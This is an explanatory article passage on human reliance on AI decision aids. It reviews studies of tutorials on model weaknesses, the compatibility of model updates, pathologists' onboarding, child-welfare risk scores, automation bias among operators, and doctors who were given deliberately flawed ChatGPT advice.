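The average gain was somewhere between 11 and 20 points, so most or all of it may have come from people learning when to choose "uncertain". Learning this can raise their scores on this test without teaching them when GPT-3.5 fails.

Results by subject show that people learned some of the lessons and misapplied others:

| Subject | Score before | Score after |
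|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all of the subjects that improved are named in the descriptions, but moral scenarios are not. The number of times participants expected the AI to fail on moral scenarios fell from 16 before the lessons to 3 afterwards, probably because they had learned that it does well on questions related to sociology. But GPT-3.5 answered only 44% of the moral scenarios correctly in the earlier study, so the lessons may have caused overreliance on these questions.

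People scored 8% on the machine learning questions, apparently because they applied a warning about mathematics and expected the AI to fail, which was marked as a mistake. This score is weak evidence that they misunderstood the AI, since GPT-3.5 had been right on only 43% of machine learning questions. The test may have included questions that GPT-3.5 happened to get right.

The test also can't settle whether vague descriptions caused the earlier failure. A learner who applies an inaccurate description correctly still gets full marks.

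### Why knowing about an error may not help

Stringham and colleagues conclude that the lessons worked and that measuring accuracy had missed the benefit. They did not measure accuracy themselves, so they are comparing two studies with different participants. The starting points also differed, because people without lessons in the accuracy trial had already read a card about GPT-3.5's strong and weak subjects, whereas participants in the Stringham study took their first test before learning any of its failure patterns.

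Still, their main argument is sound. Knowing that the AI is wrong doesn't supply the right answer. On an exam question with four options, someone who rules out the AI's answer and has no other knowledge has a one in three chance of guessing correctly. Someone with no other knowledge who only suspects that the AI is wrong may reasonably keep its answer.

The error ratio $r$ shows when avoiding the AI pays off. The AI's accuracy in a group is $1/(1+r)$, so a person who avoids it there gains only if their own accuracy is higher than that. In the exam trial, people working alone were right 53% of the time. This is what would happen if someone with that accuracy ignored the AI on a group of 60 questions:

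| Error ratio | AI right (of 60) | Person right (of 60) | Effect of avoiding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 32 | 8 fewer correct |
| 1 | 30 | 32 | 2 more correct |
| 2 | 20 | 32 | 12 more correct |

At the cutoff of 0.5, a lesson to avoid the AI helps only people who are right more than two thirds of the time on their own. Less skilled people could learn the lesson, get full marks on the test of understanding, and make worse decisions than before. Coverage and error ratio don't account for the person's own ability, which IntegrAI is meant to estimate.

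When people must answer every question, their accuracy doesn't reflect one benefit of understanding. A user who doubts the AI may be able to look something up, ask a colleague or leave the question open, but neither exam study allowed any of these. Stringham and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to guide people who know they shouldn't use the AI but can't do the task themselves.

### When an update makes a lesson wrong

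In an experiment reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. They could accept its judgment, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or they could always press "compute" for a correct answer that earned nothing. The researchers made the correct answers random, so players couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves. They could learn only which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

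Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new version made errors only on boxes where the old one had also failed, such as small blue squares. For others, it failed on boxes that the old version had judged correctly. The first kind of update improved the team's results, but the second made them worse than with no update.

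The payoffs show how this can happen. Take 100 boxes and a player who has learned exactly which 20 the old Marvin gets wrong. This player presses "compute" for those and accepts Marvin's judgment on the other 80, which earns 320 cents. Suppose the updated Marvin makes 15 errors, all among those 80 boxes. If the player keeps the same rule, they earn

$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}$$

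The size of the loss depends on the heavy penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes decisions. Players also saw the result of every round, so they could eventually learn the new pattern. Someone who took a tutorial months ago and rarely finds out whether the AI was right may not notice that the pattern has changed.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 65/80, or 81%. They also trained pairs of models on real data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, using 200 examples for the first model and 5,000 for the second. The second model always performed better, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Ordinary updates may change a model less, since few developers start with only 200 examples.

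Developers can make updates more compatible by training the new model with an added penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while a stronger one reduced performance more.

The compatibility score only accounts for lessons that become outdated because the new model fails on cases where people have learned to trust the AI. Outdated lessons can also lead people to keep avoiding the AI on cases it now handles well. GPT-3.5 had five patterns worth teaching on school mathematics and GPT-4o had one, so at least four of the five lessons would be outdated for someone who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Following them would cause underreliance, which is usually less dangerous than overreliance but loses some of the benefit of the better model.

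The newest models in that comparison are from 2024, and there seems to be no similar count for models released in 2026. More accurate models will tend to have fewer patterns that meet the same cutoff. A model that got 98% of the 4,900 school problems right would make 98 errors, an average of two for each of the 49 skills. A skill with 100 problems would need 34 of those errors to reach an error ratio of 0.5. Designers could lower the cutoff for serious decisions, as Stringham and colleagues suggest, but they would then be warning people about answers that are nearly always right.

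Each new model also requires a new test of whether people have learned its weaknesses. Researchers sometimes save time by using a language model in place of human learners. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated learners can bypass the explanations. If they do, they may predict a model's output well even when its explanations would teach a person nothing.

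## Studies of clinicians, social workers and machine operators

Most people in the trials so far were online workers or students with little skill at the task. When they doubted the AI, they often had no better answer. Professionals often have one, so learning where a model fails should help them more. But they may need less teaching about the task itself, and in some of their jobs nobody can be certain which decision was right.

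### What pathologists wanted to know

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, and they often disagree about the grade. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions for such slices.

The pathologists wanted general information about the AI at the start. They asked what it was good and bad at, what its point of view was, and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion. A doctor who knows that a colleague grades severely can take that into account. Researchers who study in-task explanations tend to assume instead that users want to know why the AI gave a particular answer.

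The model's "point of view" depends on the doctors whose grades it learned from. If they graded severely, the model will too. The design objective also matters. If developers tune a model to miss as few tumours as possible, it will raise more false alarms, so a user should give each alarm less weight.

Interviews like these can reveal questions that developers would not have thought to answer, but they can't show that the answers improve diagnoses. People may ask for facts they can't use, and in the hotel experiments, learners' opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to what they had learned. Mozannar and colleagues based their human-AI card on the pathologists' answers but did not test the card on its own.

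### Writing the lesson for a real model

The same team then had to supply this information for a model it was building. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how often the team found that it didn't have the information.

The engineers could easily report the model's strengths and weaknesses as standard performance figures, but pathologists couldn't use those figures to decide when to rely on the model, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case. The engineers had begun to compare the model with general pathologists, and found that the model was substantially better at telling grade group 1, the mildest cancer, from grade group 2.

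Figures for each grade were still not enough. Pathologists cared about the direction of a mistake, and they wanted to start from their own impression: "if I think this is group 2, how likely is it that I am grading too high?" The answer depends on the pathologist as well as the AI. Let $p$ be the share of a pathologist's "group 2" cases that are really group 1, and let $a$ be the AI's accuracy at telling the two apart. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the pathologist's, then when the pathologist says group 2 and the AI says group 1, the AI is right with probability

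$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

Here are two imaginary pathologists using an AI that is 90% accurate. Each has read 100 cases as group 2:

| Cases that are really group 1 | AI says group 1 | AI is right when it says so |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 (36 correctly) | 86% |
| 10 | 18 (9 correctly) | 50% |

When they disagree with the AI, the first pathologist should usually defer to it, while the second is about as likely to be right as the AI is. The AI's overall accuracy is the same for both, so knowing that number alone was of little use to them.

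From its comparison, the team drew a rule that pathologists who are unsure between groups 1 and 2 should consider the AI's answer carefully when it is group 1, to avoid grading too high. Pathologists can always tell when this rule applies, because they know whether they are hesitating and what the AI's answer is. Many rules for the blurred road photographs lacked this advantage. However, the rule is based on pathologists in general, and someone who rarely grades too high would gain less from it.

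Pathologists also asked about kinds of tissue that they find hard themselves, such as crushed samples. The team couldn't answer at first because its data had a cancer grade for each sample but no label for crushed tissue. Adding such labels takes a lot of experts' time, and the team did so only when the model had stopped improving and the engineers wanted to find its weak spots. The team could then also use the labels to answer the pathologists' questions.

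Some of the model's mistakes were infrequent but strange. It could split a single gland down the middle and label one half cancerous, which no pathologist would do. Individual engineers knew of different errors like this, but nobody had collected them. The tutorial explained that the model had learned visual patterns, not biology, and the team found it helpful to add one or two examples of these strange errors.

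The engineers needed help too. When the team asked what information a model used, one engineer answered "images and metadata". The team got much more useful answers when it asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model does *not* receive. One answer was how the disease had progressed over time.

Writing the tutorial led the developers to change the model. Pathologists worried far more about missed tumours than about false alarms, since they could check an alarm but might never look at a spot the AI had passed over. The developers retuned the model to miss fewer tumours and collected more examples of the cases that pathologists found tricky, which was a more direct remedy than teaching users about the model's weaknesses.

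### What the pathologists remembered

Twenty pathologists read the finished tutorial as a set of slides, then graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks, with a short summary each week as a reminder. With the AI, they agreed more often with specialists' grades and worked faster. They all had the tutorial, so the study can't separate its effect from the AI's.

Seventeen participants answered questions about the training afterwards. Many said the rule about groups 1 and 2 was the most valuable part, and several described using it on difficult cases. Others valued knowing that specialists in urological pathology had provided the correct answers used to test the model. One said that without this background they might have been more willing to ignore the model and go with their own first impression. A few were less surprised by the model's odd errors because they had already read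 about them.

Only nine of the 17 mentioned the rule, despite the weekly reminders. One pathologist found the material hard to absorb without seeing how the tools worked in practice, which is an argument for putting some cases in the lesson. Cai and colleagues compared the accuracy of those who mentioned the rule with that of those who didn't:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule (9 people) | 71% | 78% |
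| Did not mention it (8 people) | 69% | 72% |

The difference between the groups was significant with the AI ($p = 0.003$) but not without it ($p = 0.48$). We would expect this if the rule helped, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact and say it can't establish cause. People who found that the rule worked for them had more reason to mention it at the end. Careful readers may also remember more of a tutorial and use an AI better for reasons unrelated to the rule.

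The more relevant comparison is between the two gains from the AI, about 7 points and 3 points, but the paper's three tests don't include it. A trial could settle the question by giving everyone the AI but only a random half the rule.

### Social workers and the limits of a score

Screeners at child-welfare hotlines decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate, and some see a risk score from a model. In *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), three teams of screeners reviewed cases with a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years.

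All three teams had reservations about using the model for decisions. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Another concern was that the model could discourage critical thinking. The screeners didn't need help understanding the possible consequences of their decisions, because they already had extensive training in this. A tutorial for them could therefore skip most of the explanation of the task and concentrate on the model.

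A tutorial on the child-welfare score would be hard to write in the same way as the ones for hotel reviews or traffic lights. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so a tutorial can show whether the AI was right. The child-welfare score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but the screener has to decide whether someone should look into a report now. A child may need help and never be removed, so even a perfect prediction of removal would not settle that decision.

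In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose that training in such jobs should instead aim for "critical use", the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. This is a standard for how someone reaches a decision, so it doesn't require a correct answer for every case.

If a family has a low score but the caller describes a fresh injury and says that a violent relative has just moved in, the screener has a good reason to treat the case as more urgent than the score indicates, because the model didn't have the caller's account. But if the caller's main point is that somebody reported the family two years ago, and the model already uses past reports, the screener would count the same fact twice by raising the risk again. Screeners therefore need to know roughly what went into a score to use it critically.

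In a randomised online experiment, researchers trained participants through practice, giving them a rapid series of AI-assisted screening decisions with no real consequences. Novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. They explained their decisions by referring to the written accounts of each case, which were not part of the model's input, and used these accounts to decide when to rely on its predictions.

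The method can work even where nobody knows the correct answers. But because it compares novices with experienced workers, it is only as reliable as those workers' judgment. Experienced people can share a bias, which a novice could also learn to imitate.

Some evidence suggests that the experienced workers' disagreement is worth imitating. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child maltreatment hotline after it adopted a scoring tool. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

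The two findings are consistent, but they don't prove that practice teaches novices to catch wrong scores. To show that, a study would have to compare how trained and untrained novices judge cases that include some scores the researchers know to be wrong.

### Letting operators see the aid fail

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators worried about overreliance long before today's AI decision aids existed. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the trade magazine The Pathologist, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished two kinds of error that result. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, and an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other evidence.

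The distinction matters for teaching because the pathologists' rule about grade groups 1 and 2 applies when the AI has produced an output. It doesn't protect against a tumour that the AI failed to mark, because nothing on the screen prompts the pathologist to think about it. The magazine quotes a report of errors of commission, in which wrong AI advice overturned initially correct evaluations in 7% of cases.

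An early remedy was to let operators experience an aid's failures during training. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants had experienced rare failures of the aid in training. Participants could look up the information needed to verify a diagnosis, and the researchers recorded how much of it they checked before acting.

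Participants who had seen the aid fail checked more, but still incompletely. The experiment had 24 participants, each of whom provided many observations of checking but very few of responses to wrong advice. It was therefore much better suited to measuring how people check than how often they follow wrong advice.

This result is more encouraging than the one He and colleagues got from their debugging exercise, in which people saw an AI misjudge half of a set of hotel reviews and then simply relied on it less. The difference may be that process operators can check a suspect diagnosis against the readings, whereas people judging hotel reviews have nothing comparable to look up. The failures in the 2008 training were also rare, so they gave a less misleading picture of the aid.

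*(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) trained people in good habits instead of showing them what goes wrong. Participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine learning aid. According to the researchers, operators in such tasks typically decide on too little evidence and seldom use automation appropriately. The training therefore required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, after which they could choose for themselves.

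Once people had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required. They still did better than they had on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues see this as a promising way to train operators who want to keep control over when they use automation.

The comparison with unaided trials doesn't isolate the effect of training, because people with a useful aid should do better than people without one even if nobody has trained them. Both habits declined as soon as the requirement ended, so a lesson that depends on habit may need repeating, like the pathologists' weekly summary.

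### AI as a teacher and AI as an assistant

The pathologists and operators were learning to work with an aid. An AI can also help teach the task itself, whether or not the learner will have it at work. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis that separated these two uses. Of the 336 medical students, some had AI input during training, some had AI help while making diagnoses, and some had both.

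| | No AI help in practice | AI help in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI input in training** | Baseline | What the assistant adds |
| **AI input in training** | What the training adds | Both together |

Unlike most of the tutorial experiments, this design can separate what students learned from the AI and could use without it (left column) from whether the training still helps when the assistant is available (right column).

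The researchers propose that the two uses can have a joint effect on what people can do. Training and the assistant reinforce each other only if the gain from having both is larger than the sum of their separate gains. If training adds 5 points and the assistant adds 10, students with both would score 15 points higher simply because they know more and also have help. That higher score wouldn't be enough to show that the training had made them better at using the assistant.

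Higher accuracy also wouldn't show that students had learned to reject wrong advice. They could get better at reading scans, and do better with an assistant, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Training that isn't designed to teach the AI's weak points may well have this result, so a designer who cares about overreliance would have to teach those separately.

Medical students also have less expertise than doctors, which can make a large difference. MIT IMES's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study comparing clinicians with non-experts. The non-experts deferred most to the AI when it came with explanations from a language model, and were more confident in their wrong answers. Clinicians resisted incorrect explanations. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against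 it, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

If that is right, trained doctors would be misled less than results from novices suggest. They would also benefit more from knowing where the AI fails, because they can act on that knowledge.

### Doctors who had already had AI training

Doctors accept some kinds of wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six fictitious patients to diagnose and let them consult ChatGPT if they wished. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly gave them either error-free suggestions or ones to which they had added serious clinical mistakes.

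NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70% of the doctors in the trial consulted ChatGPT. The doctors had twenty hours of training, far more than in any of the other trials, where most tutorials took minutes. Those given the flawed suggestions still got significantly lower scores for their diagnostic reasoning.

It is tempting to conclude that the course didn't work, but the trial can't show this because every doctor had taken it. Suppose the wrong advice lowered the trained doctors' scores by 10 points. These are three possibilities for doctors without the course:

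| Loss from wrong advice without the course | Loss with the course | What the course did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 points | Halved the damage |
| 10 points | 10 points | Nothing |
| 5 points | 10 points | Made doctors more vulnerable |

The trial is compatible with all three possibilities. The last is plausible because a course that makes people comfortable with a chatbot could also make them less suspicious of it. To tell the three apart, the trial would have needed a group of untrained doctors, also divided between correct and flawed suggestions.

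The word "damage" may overstate the effect of the flawed suggestions, because doctors with error-free suggestions may have scored higher than they would have alone. If doctors would score 80 with good advice and 70 with either flawed advice or none, then the flawed advice failed to help but did no harm. A third group without ChatGPT would show how much of the difference was harm.

A related trial has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* starts from the question of whether training improves doctors' reasoning when they have a language model, but all 60 doctors in the trial had been trained in AI. Comparing them with one another can show what a language model adds for trained doctors, but not the effect of the training.

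A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to protect doctors from automation bias during the task. Every participant again had training in AI. According to the trial listing site DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of structured training on ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating the output.

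The 72 doctors each judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of the scores that three language models from different families gave the recommendation.

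Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed recommendations, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases. Evidently, a cue about the specific case still helped trained doctors considerably, and they didn't have to remember a lesson or recognise when it applied.

The cues might work less well on mistakes that a chatbot makes by itself. The researchers planted the errors in this study, so three other language models had a fair chance of detecting them. But when a chatbot makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, and the light would then stay green. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so almost any increase in suspicion would raise the overall score. That score therefore doesn't show whether doctors became better at telling good recommendations from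 bad or just more suspicious.

None of these trials randomly assigned doctors to have or not have a tutorial on a particular model's weaknesses. The ten-hour requirement covers prompts and checking output, which are general skills. Some medical schools are starting to add practice on cases. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot for a diagnostic exercise. A randomised version could give all the students the lecture, assign half of them to the exercise, and then test everyone on a mixture of right and wrong advice.

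### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires training but gives little detail on how to do it. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they would use the AI. Article 26 required organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission proposed loosening the Article 4 duty in 2025, and lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, so employers' current duties and their start dates are those in the amended text. The 2024 wording of the two articles set no minimum length for the training, required no test of whether people could recognise wrong advice, and did not distinguish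 a general lecture on AI from practice on cases that the particular system gets wrong.
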